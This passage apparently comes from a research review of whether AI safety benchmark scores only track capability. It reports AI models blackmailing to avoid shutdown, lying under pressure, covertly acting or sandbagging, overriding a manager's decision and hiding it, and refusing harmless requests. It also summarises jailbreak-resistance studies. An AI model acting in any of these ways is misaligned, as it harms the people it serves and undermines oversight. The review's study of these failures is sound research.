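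Models D and E have the same safety score, but D scored higher than its capability predicts and E scored lower. C has the largest positive remainder even though it scores four points below E. Someone choosing a model to use might still prefer E because it is safer than C on this test, but someone looking for a developer whose safety methods are worth copying would look at C's first.

The remainder could be only noise. One check is to calculate it for two safety tests and see whether the same models do better than predicted on both. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with ranks instead of raw scores, using models released in 2024 and 2025. They predicted each model's safety rank from its results on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. One safety test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The other measures whether a model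 answers harmful requests that use known jailbreaks.

The remainders from these two tests had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce that, so the models probably differ in their willingness to help with harm in ways that knowledge tests don't predict. The strength of the correlation is uncertain. Resampling the developers gave a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97, and the study is a small exploratory preprint.

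### Why the correlation cannot credit scale alone

In the invented example, capability predicts most of the safety score, but that doesn't mean it caused it. Developers that can afford more compute may also pay for more human feedback, hire more safety researchers and test more thoroughly. Suppose that

safety = a × capability + b × safety work

safety work = k × capability + other differences

and that the other differences are unrelated to capability. The slope of the line is then a + bk. A slope of 6 could mean that capability does everything (a = 6 and bk = 0), that safety work does everything (a = 0 and bk = 6), or anything in between. The table would look the same in every case.

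Adjusting safety scores for capability can understate what safety research contributes, because the remaining differences in scores reflect only the safety work that does not rise with capability. If every developer increased its safety work in step with its models' capability, that work could account for the whole trend in safety scores, and the remaining differences would show none of it.

Among base models, which have had no post-training, Ren and colleagues found that test scores correlated with capability at 0.91 for QuALITY, 0.70 for ETHICS, 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.64 for MT-Bench. Refusal training and human feedback can't explain these correlations, so capability is probably enough to raise scores on these tests. Differences in pretraining might also contribute, such as better-filtered text or the instruction data that some developers include.

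On harmful requests, by contrast, more capable base models gave harmful answers more often. Capability had a correlation of −0.66 with resisting direct harmful requests and −0.79 with resisting human-written jailbreaks. Among chat models the correlations were weaker, at −0.18 and −0.31, probably because developers varied widely in how strongly they trained their models to refuse. The correlations do not measure how much harmful behaviour the training removed, since a correlation can shrink without any change in the average rate of harmful answers.

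On IFEval, the correlation with general capability was only 0.17 among base models, compared with 0.58 among chat models. Post-training may let a capable model use its ability to follow instructions, which would be an interaction between scale and technique. Alternatively, the developers of the most capable models may have done the best post-training. These correlations fit both explanations.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that models with similar knowledge scores differ in safety depending on who made them. In a larger set of 41 models, the correlation between capability and safety within each developer's own models averaged 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks and −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. After adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for roughly 57% of the remaining variation in ranks on the jailbreak test and 34% on the blackmail and leaking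 test. However, each developer contributed only a few models, and the study can't identify which of a developer's practices made the difference. Controlled comparisons within one model family can remove more of this uncertainty.

A user who gets fewer false answers is better off even if the whole gain came from a larger model, but the correlation casts doubt on the claim that safety research produced the gain. A gain on one test also does not make a model safer overall. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of chemistry, where the ability that makes a model a good tutor also makes it more useful to someone planning harm. Ren and colleagues agree that a more capable model can be both more truthful and more dangerous.

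### Low correlations and poor tests

It would be a mistake to assume that a benchmark with a low correlation must measure safety well. Random error in a test weakens its correlation with everything else. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

where a test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. Suppose the true correlation between a safety property and capability is 0.8, and the capability score has no error. If the safety test has a reliability of 0.2, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.2, or about 0.36. By Ren and colleagues' standard that is low, although the property depends heavily on capability. They accept that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, and they note that scores on MACHIAVELLI differed little between models.

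Correlations between test scores are also less reliable when they come from only a few models. In their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between resisting harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless agent behaviour, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

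A safety test can also reward a lack of ability. AgentHarm gives a high safety score to an agent that refuses a harmful task, but also to one that tries and fails. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest of the 18 models but was among the weakest on GPQA, so its score may come partly from failed attempts as well as refusals.

Test format also matters. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. A shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by a language model, was a better predictor of the correlation between two benchmarks than a shared stated purpose. Many capability benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and so are QuALITY, ETHICS and the version of TruthfulQA in the table. Some of their high correlations with capability may therefore come from models' skill at taking such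 tests. Format can't explain all the high correlations, since MT-Bench uses free answers and its scores also follow capability closely.

### Working on what scale does not solve

Ren and colleagues conclude from their results that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will persist or get worse as models become more capable. Like the forum post *The Sweet Lesson*, they start from Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" about computation. They argue that if a safety property already improves with capability, making models larger will probably solve much of the problem anyway. They also want anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, and developers to stop claiming safety progress from benchmarks that mostly track capability.

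Ren and colleagues think a good safety technique makes a safety property start improving with scale, because researchers can then move on to something else. This fits well with the post's advice to choose methods that improve with compute, but Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with which problems to choose.

The advice assumes that today's correlations will last, and they may not. When TruthfulQA appeared in 2021, larger models did worse on it, but by 2024 more capable models did better, even among base models. A researcher who had used the early trend to choose a long-term problem would have chosen one that scale later reduced. A property that now improves with capability could also stop improving.

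The correlation may also be confounded. If a score rises with capability because the developers of capable models work hard on that property, the rise might stop once they follow the advice to work on something else. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size or speed of an improvement. If false answers always became less common as models got larger, but fell only from 31% to 30% over the whole range, the correlation would be perfect even though the largest models still gave almost as many false answers as the smallest.

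The sharpest disagreement is over whether alignment is distinct from capability. Ren and colleagues report the argument that alignment concerns whether people can direct a system towards a goal, which is different from how able the system is. They also report the argument that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its goals do. They reply that the standard tests of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, mostly measure capability, and they conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research.

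That conclusion goes further than the data. The correlations show that these two tests are poor measures of whether people can direct a model, but not that larger models are easier to direct in the situations that worry alignment researchers. Ren and colleagues concede part of this when they say that, if alignment problems persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. Both sides therefore have a reason to want tests that measure safety separately from general capability.

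### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure a model's honesty separately from its knowledge. A model may give a false answer because it does not know the true one, so a test like TruthfulQA can count ignorance as dishonesty. MASK counts an answer as a lie only if it contradicts what the same model says when it has no reason to lie.

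Take the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test first puts the model under pressure, for example by having it write a press statement for someone who would benefit from a different figure. It then asks the model for the figure neutrally, three times, to establish what the model believes. For yes-or-no claims it adds two indirect questions. A judge model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program makes two comparisons:

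- honesty: does the statement under pressure match the belief?
- accuracy: does the belief match the truth?

A model that wrongly says under pressure that the rate was 15% is honest but inaccurate if it believes that figure. If it knows the right figure, its beliefs are accurate but its answer is dishonest.

The researchers collected 1,500 examples written by people. They avoided names like "ABC Company" because a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Their hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic labels 86.4% of the time.

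Models from 2024 and early 2025 lied often, at rates of 63% for Grok 2, 44.5% for GPT-4o and 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. So, as the benchmark's designers intended, a developer could not raise the honesty score just by training a larger model.

The negative figure is harder to interpret than the positive one. MASK does not count a lie when the model evades the question or has no consistent belief, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 40 questions out of 100 and lies on 20 of them, while a large one has a consistent belief on 90 and lies on 36. The small model scores 80% for honesty and the large one 64%, although the large model lies on 40% of the questions where it has a consistent belief and the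 small one on 50%. Some of the decline in honesty scores with compute may therefore come from larger models having consistent beliefs more often.

Part of the decline may also reflect obedience. The pressure to lie can come from a system prompt, which developers use to set a model's role, so a model that follows instructions well may be more willing to lie for whoever wrote the prompt. A more controllable model could therefore look less honest. The published comparison does not separate these possibilities.

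The clearest evidence that something other than scale can improve honesty comes from experiments that keep a model's size fixed. Starting the system prompt with an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 8.8 points for the 13-billion-parameter version. Training that moves the model's internal signals closer to those it produces when told to be honest raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively, but neither method came close to eliminating lies.

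### Evidence from newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the full 2024 analysis on newer models. Several studies have repeated parts of it.

The comparison by Desai and colleagues is the closest in breadth. They found that models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety concept. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The general findings held for both the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after. BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The study did not calculate a capabilities component and remove its effect, so it supports the broad warning about safetywashing but does not update the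 earlier figures.

Wang and colleagues did adjust for capability, but with only two knowledge tests and far fewer safety measures. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, capability correlated at 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. In their larger set of about 40 models, the correlations were 0.34 and −0.16. The intervals for both changes include zero, so the differences between the two sets may be due to chance. In the larger set, more capable models probably resisted jailbreaks somewhat better, since the interval for that correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.60.

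*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety as agents and their general quality, as measured by their ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Ren and colleagues had counted that same rating as a test of alignment. A study's result can therefore depend as much on what it counts as capability as on which safety test it uses.

Safety may not be a single trait that can be compared with capability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models. Explaining 77% took three factors: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with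 correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 for two of the refusal tests. A developer could raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests of all kinds, and capability would not explain the rise.

A commercial model's safety score may measure its developer's filters rather than the model itself. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both received perfect scores because filters in their developers' services blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the models. The scores are good evidence about the filters, but they don't show how either model would have answered.

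## Resistance to misuse: model size against safeguards work

A jailbreak is a way of presenting a harmful request so that a model answers it despite its safeguards. Resistance to jailbreaks is one part of controllability, and tests of it measure how well a model keeps refusing when people deliberately try to defeat its safeguards. These tests are a poor guide to whether an agent stays within its authorised scope, because an agent can exceed that scope without any attacker.

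Released models usually differ in many ways at once. Researchers therefore isolate the effect of size by comparing models from one family that had the same post-training, and the effect of post-training by comparing models built on the same base model.

### Same training, different sizes

*aiXamine*, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, tested 121 models in nine areas, including resistance to jailbreaks, factual accuracy, secure programming and privacy. Each area is scored from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the average. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but by only about 3 more points at 27 billion. Other families showed a similar pattern. *aiXamine* concludes that a model needs about 4 billion parameters to learn complex safety behaviour, and that above this size post-training matters more.

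The overall score is a mixture of safety and ability, though. Of the 14.4 points that Qwen3.5 gained up to 4 billion parameters, about 4.1 came from better factual accuracy and 4.9 from better resistance to jailbreaks. The separate scores give a less tidy picture:

| Model | Overall score | Resistance to jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 63.9 | 67.6 | 81.9 |
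| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 71.8 | 58.3 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 72.8 | 55.4 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 74.0 | 47.8 | 94.0 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 61.1 | 53.5 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 65.4 | 49.2 | 90.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 69.4 | 49.7 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 70.5 | 48.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 59.0 | 54.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 63.5 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
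| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 73.4 | 98.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 76.3 | 99.5 | 79.6 |

In Llama and Gemma, the larger models have better overall scores but resist jailbreaks less well. In Qwen3.5, resistance improves by 45 points, 36 of them between 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. That jump could be a real threshold, but neither of the other families has one there, so it could also reflect a difference in how Alibaba trained the two models. The overall score does not plateau in every family either, since Gemma 3 gained 4.3 points between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and another 4.0 between 4 billion and 12 billion.

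The four Llama models come from three releases, so differences in post-training may explain some of the fall in scores. A very small model may also fail to understand a disguised request, and a confused answer counts as safe. Part of the decline may therefore come from larger models understanding the requests better, much as a weak agent can score well on AgentHarm by failing at the harmful task.

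Models of the same size can differ far more in jailbreak resistance than models of different sizes within the Llama or Gemma families. At 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 scored 48.0, Gemma 2 67.0 and Qwen3.5 99.5. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored about twice as high as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. These models differ in pretraining as well as post-training, so safety training may not explain the whole difference, but size can't be the main explanation.

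Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, examined whether safety varied with size in 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They measured how often each model gave an unsafe response to harmful prompts, and ranked the models by their worst results across several attack settings. They found no consistent relationship with size. Gemma became safer as it got larger, while the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families became less safe. Some of these trends are based on very few models, only two in Gemma's case. In *aiXamine*, Gemma 3's resistance to jailbreaks hardly changed between the same two sizes. The two studies used different attacks and scoring, which could explain why a small trend appeared in only one of them.

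Newer models were not reliably safer. Seed-OSS-36B, released in August 2025, did worse than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from more than a year earlier. Li and colleagues suggest that differences between model families reflect how much developers invested in safety, but did not measure that investment.

These results cannot show what happens in the leading commercial models, which are probably much larger than the open ones. They also cover only how released models behave, not how much training a developer would need to make a larger model equally resistant.

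### Same base model, different post-training

In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used worked reasoning from its R1 model to train smaller models, including one built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *aiXamine* compares this distilled model with the ordinary Llama 3.1 of the same size:

| Test area | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Distilled from R1 |
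|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Refusing harmful requests and avoiding toxic text | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | 90.3 | 89.2 |

The study's most striking result, the fall from 56.9 to 2.6, comes from adversarial robustness tests. These use ordinary language tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, with the wording changed to confuse the model. They don't measure whether it refuses harmful requests. The researchers argue that distillation made the model too certain of its answers, so that small changes in wording could lead it to a wrong one. They also found that its internal signals on 50 such prompts barely resembled the original model's.

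A simpler possible explanation for the score of 2.6 is that the distilled model often failed to give a recognisable answer. Most of these tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would score close to 50. Testing both models on the same tasks in their original wording would help to separate sensitivity to wording from a general failure to answer in the required format.

Distillation does not always cause this collapse. DeepSeek's distilled version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 7.9 on adversarial robustness, but its version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 65.6. Another developer's distillation method improved the robustness of Qwen2.5.

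The distilled Llama was 11.5 points worse at resisting jailbreaks than the original, a larger gap than the 7.6 points between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. It answered about as many harmless requests as the original, so the loss of safety didn't come with a gain in usefulness on that measure.

Li and colleagues report an even larger change in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Under one type of attack, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation. They say the starting point was Meta's instruction-tuned model, so distillation apparently undid refusals the model had already learned. DeepSeek started some of its other distilled models from base models that had not been instruction-tuned. Those models can be unsafe because they never learned to refuse, which requires a different remedy.

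Post-training for reasoning doesn't always reduce safety. Alibaba made two versions of Qwen3-Next from the same base model, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. In the study by Li and colleagues, the reasoning version was among the three safest models and much safer than the direct-answer version. But with Mistral's Ministral 3, the direct-answer version was safer.

Some models can either answer directly or reason first, which allows a clean comparison because the parameters stay the same. When Li and colleagues ran one test without their added attacks, four such models gave unsafe responses to 9.3% of harmful prompts when answering directly and 16.3% when reasoning first. But a response counted as unsafe if the written reasoning was harmful, even when the model went on to refuse. Counting only the final answers, the rate with reasoning was 10.8%, so most of the increase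 came from the reasoning text. Under the strongest attacks, reasoning made models safer, apparently because it sometimes led them partway through to the conclusion that they should not continue. Extra computation when answering can therefore help a model resist misuse without any change in its size.

### What it takes to break a commercial system

Fixed tests don't measure how well a model resists attackers who keep trying. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) therefore measured how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests. They tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. Breaking the earlier system took 10 minutes, and breaking the later one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The experts used a publicly known weakness to break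 the first system but had to develop a new method for the second.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The figure compares just two unnamed systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it does not establish a general trend. The Institute found much less progress for some other systems and other kinds of misuse. It also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Once jailbroken, a system answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. The safeguards made misuse slower and more expensive but did not prevent it.

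The Institute found no strong evidence that more capable systems resist attacks better without extra safeguards, although it had thought they might. It compared models' scores on the knowledge test GPQA with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 in strength, close to the 0.34 that Wang and colleagues found between capability and resistance to jailbreaks in their larger set of models. Capability may have a small effect, but it is a poor predictor of which systems will resist attack. A more capable system can even be easier to attack if it can interpret inputs that a weaker monitoring model cannot.

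The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into developing, testing and deploying them. The progress on biological misuse came after several companies had added layers of protection, including training models to reason about safety rules, monitoring conversations live, and finding and fixing universal jailbreaks quickly. The Institute was in a good position to judge because it worked with the companies on some of these defences. But it gives no figures for what each company spent, and its testers judged the link between effort and results rather than measuring it.

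Differences within a single system support that judgement. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by one of the Institute's researchers, a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. If size or general ability protected a model, one would expect the protection to be more even. Companies had concentrated on the misuse they feared most, and a monitor built to catch questions about biological weapons may not detect fraud.

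*aiXamine* also found that a model's resistance can vary by type of attack. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 95 on two sets of jailbreaks but only 20 on a third, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96 on that third set. Both are smaller, cheaper models that companies sell alongside their largest ones, so a model evidently doesn't need to be its company's largest to resist an adaptive attacker.

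Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much harder to protect. A user can cheaply train away their refusals and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer can't repair copies people already have. Davies estimates that they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. This difference depends on who controls the model after release, so neither a larger model nor better refusal training can remove it. The Institute reports early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can stop a model from learning dangerous skills, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

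Newer tests suggest that the gap between developers has persisted. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested four leading models under identical conditions:

| Model | Estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak |
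|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found below \$14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below \$14,000 |
| Grok 4.5 | Under \$300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under \$300 |

All four were frontier models, so a lack of scale probably doesn't explain the weaker results. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences other developers were already using. If those defences would work as well elsewhere, the companies whose models did worse could catch up by adopting and maintaining them, without a scientific advance or a larger model.

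In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Automation could make expert hours a less useful measure of security, because a program may find, with little human effort, an attack that would take a person all day. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that testing by the company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

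These studies agree that protection is uneven, but they measure it in hours of work, dollars and percentages, which can't be converted into one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a shared scale for rating jailbreaks used in cyber attacks. The scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to find and use, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

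### The cost in harmless requests

Safeguards have to be judged partly by over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would be impossible to misuse but useless. Across the models in *aiXamine*, those more resistant to jailbreaks tended to answer a smaller share of harmless test requests (a correlation of −0.39), although this relationship accounts for only about 15% of the variation.

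OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.9 for resistance to jailbreaks, but answered only 15% of the requests in a test of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. On three other tests of harmless requests, it answered between 87% and 96%, so the 15% does not estimate how often it would answer an ordinary user. The figure is more relevant to someone whose work involves sensitive subjects, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a moderator asking about hate speech.

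Even a small rise in the rate of wrongful refusals can affect many people, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and 20,000 harmless ones that resemble them. If stricter training raises the refusal rate from 90% to 99% for harmful requests and from 5% to 15% for the harmless ones, the service refuses 90 more harmful requests and 2,000 more harmless ones. That trade-off might be reasonable for preventing help with a biological weapon, but not for preventing rude jokes. If only 200 harmless requests resembled the harmful ones, the service would wrongly refuse just 20 more. This is one reason biological misuse may be easier to defend against. The UK AI Security Institute notes that strict safeguards have fewer drawbacks in categories with few legitimate uses.

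Developers can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks without making it refuse more harmless requests. In *aiXamine*, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 70.5 for resistance to jailbreaks and answered 67% of the harmless requests, while its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 98.5 and answered 82%. The comparison doesn't show what caused either improvement.

Scale also seems to help here. In all three families in the earlier table, the largest model answered at least 10 percentage points more of the harmless requests than the smallest. In Llama and Gemma, this may be partly because larger models refuse less of everything, since their resistance to jailbreaks fell. Qwen3.5 improved on both measures, which suggests that the larger model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Similarly, in Bai and colleagues' reward models, giving more weight to harmlessness worsened the larger model's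 judgement of helpfulness much less than the smaller model's.

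## Conduct of autonomous agents: the effect of targeted safety training

A jailbreak requires a person who wants the model to do harm, but an agent can do harm that nobody intended, because it may come across a harmful shortcut partway through an ordinary job.

Chat training like InstructGPT's, with one prompt and one answer at a time, gives a model little practice at deciding whether to carry on, stop or ask for permission partway through a task. An agent might receive a harmless instruction to deal with some e-mail and, forty messages later, come across an opportunity to overstep its authority. It then has to make that decision even though nobody has asked it for anything it should refuse.

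### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published a test of this kind, set in a fictional company. In one version, the model's stated goal is to serve American interests and its task is to read and answer e-mail. The messages show that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model, with his superiors' approval, and that he is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object to it openly, or threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

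Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards never did. In the technical account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. The safety training might have rewarded the wrong behaviour, or training for other abilities might have had a bad side effect. The third possibility was that the safety training did not extend to situations like the one tested, so the model continued the story much as its base model would.

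They favour the third explanation. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools, and its pretraining text included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that training had tied good conduct partly to the name. Anthropic also ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, and the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly. This result counts against the first explanation, but it is weaker evidence against the second because the run focused on safety data and could show little about the side effects of training for other abilities.

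### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training. They measured how often the model misbehaved, on average, across three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, Sonnet 4's average rate was 22%, which is not comparable with Opus 4's 96% because that figure covers only blackmail.

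| Further training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples with the reasons discussed | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

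The first set contained about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptations very similar to those in the test, but training on them removed only a third of the misbehaviour. To get examples with reasons, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt, such as to think carefully about an AI agent's role and to respect people's final decisions. They deleted these instructions before training on the answers, so the model learned to answer as if the instructions were there, much as in the context distillation of Askell and colleagues. When they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, the results were similar, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

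In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by getting round someone's oversight, and the model only explains what to consider. These conversations involve no tools, but they improved the model's conduct as an agent as much as a test-like dataset 28 times larger did. Chat training can therefore affect what an agent does. The earlier chat data may have fallen short because of both what it taught and its lack of tools.

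Anthropic concludes that reasons matter more than actions in training. The experiments support this, but they can't separate the effect of good reasons from that of better answers overall. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The rewriting could have changed the tone, detail and quality of the advice as well as its reasoning.

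Training on the test-like data reduced misbehaviour on the three tests but not in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate could have wrongly concluded that the training had reduced misbehaviour in general.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. The stories were not about blackmail, but after some ordinary chat training the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Adding tool descriptions to safety exercises also helped a little, even though the exercises didn't require tools.

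### Why the fall from 96% to zero is harder to explain

All these experiments compare versions of the same model, so differences in model size can't explain the results. The comparison between Opus 4 and later Claude models is much less controlled, because Anthropic also changed its training data, reinforcement learning environments and rewards over the same period, and the models became more capable.

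The first zero is particularly hard to interpret because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Anthropic also trained Sonnet 4.5 this way. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. According to Kutasov and colleagues, no other released models had this training, so it can't explain the later zeros.

Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every released model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements. Familiarity with the test might explain some of these, since later models' pretraining data may include Anthropic's published blackmail study. This could not have affected the experiments, which used models whose pretraining ended before the study was published. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at different scales.

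A model can score perfectly on blackmail and still overstep in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models from six developers a fictional research project that the model had objected to. The manager had considered the objection and decided to go ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.7 in 2. They told the team what they had done, which is much better than hiding it, but they still overrode a decision that was the manager's to make.

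Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11. Lynch and colleagues advise against ranking models by these figures, because they searched for scenarios that produced failures and developed this one mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5.

### Training against covert actions, and models that suspect a test

The largest measured reduction outside Anthropic comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing a task badly. In tests unlike the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The study again compared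 versions of the same model, so scale played no part in the reduction.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, makes the result harder to interpret. After the training, the models' written reasoning mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. Some of the reduction in covert actions may therefore come from models that had become better at spotting tests, and the study can't determine how much of the reduction would remain in real use.

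Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the original blackmail study, found a similar pattern. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test.

That pattern doesn't always appear. In the research-project scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. These numbers are too small to show an effect in either direction, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

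### Shaping expectations before post-training

If agents misbehave partly because their pretraining text describes AIs misbehaving, developers could add text about AIs that behave well. OpenAI tried this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three runs of a model similar in size to o4-mini. The first run used 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs chose the aligned action. The second used the same number of documents in which AIs chose the misaligned action, and the third skipped midtraining. All three models then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

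On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good examples ranked first and the one trained on bad examples last, as expected. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on either set of documents did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. In the tests of agents, the three models did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures of any kind may help a model learn good behaviour more quickly later, but it has not tested that explanation.

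This seems to contradict Anthropic's success with documents and stories, but the experiments differ in several ways. OpenAI used fictional scenarios from an earlier study, while Anthropic's documents also explained the character and values it wanted Claude to have. After the documents, OpenAI trained on mathematics, code and reasoning, while Anthropic trained for harmlessness. The results also partly agree, since the model trained on good examples did better than the other two on OpenAI's version of the blackmail test.

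The later alignment training may make the difference. A May 2026 post on Anthropic's research blog reports that teaching a model the contents of its behavioural specification improves how it generalises from later alignment training. OpenAI omitted that later training to measure the effect of the documents alone. On present evidence, documents are a useful addition to safety training for agents, but there is little reason to expect them to replace it.

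### Two ways to finish training Claude Mythos 5

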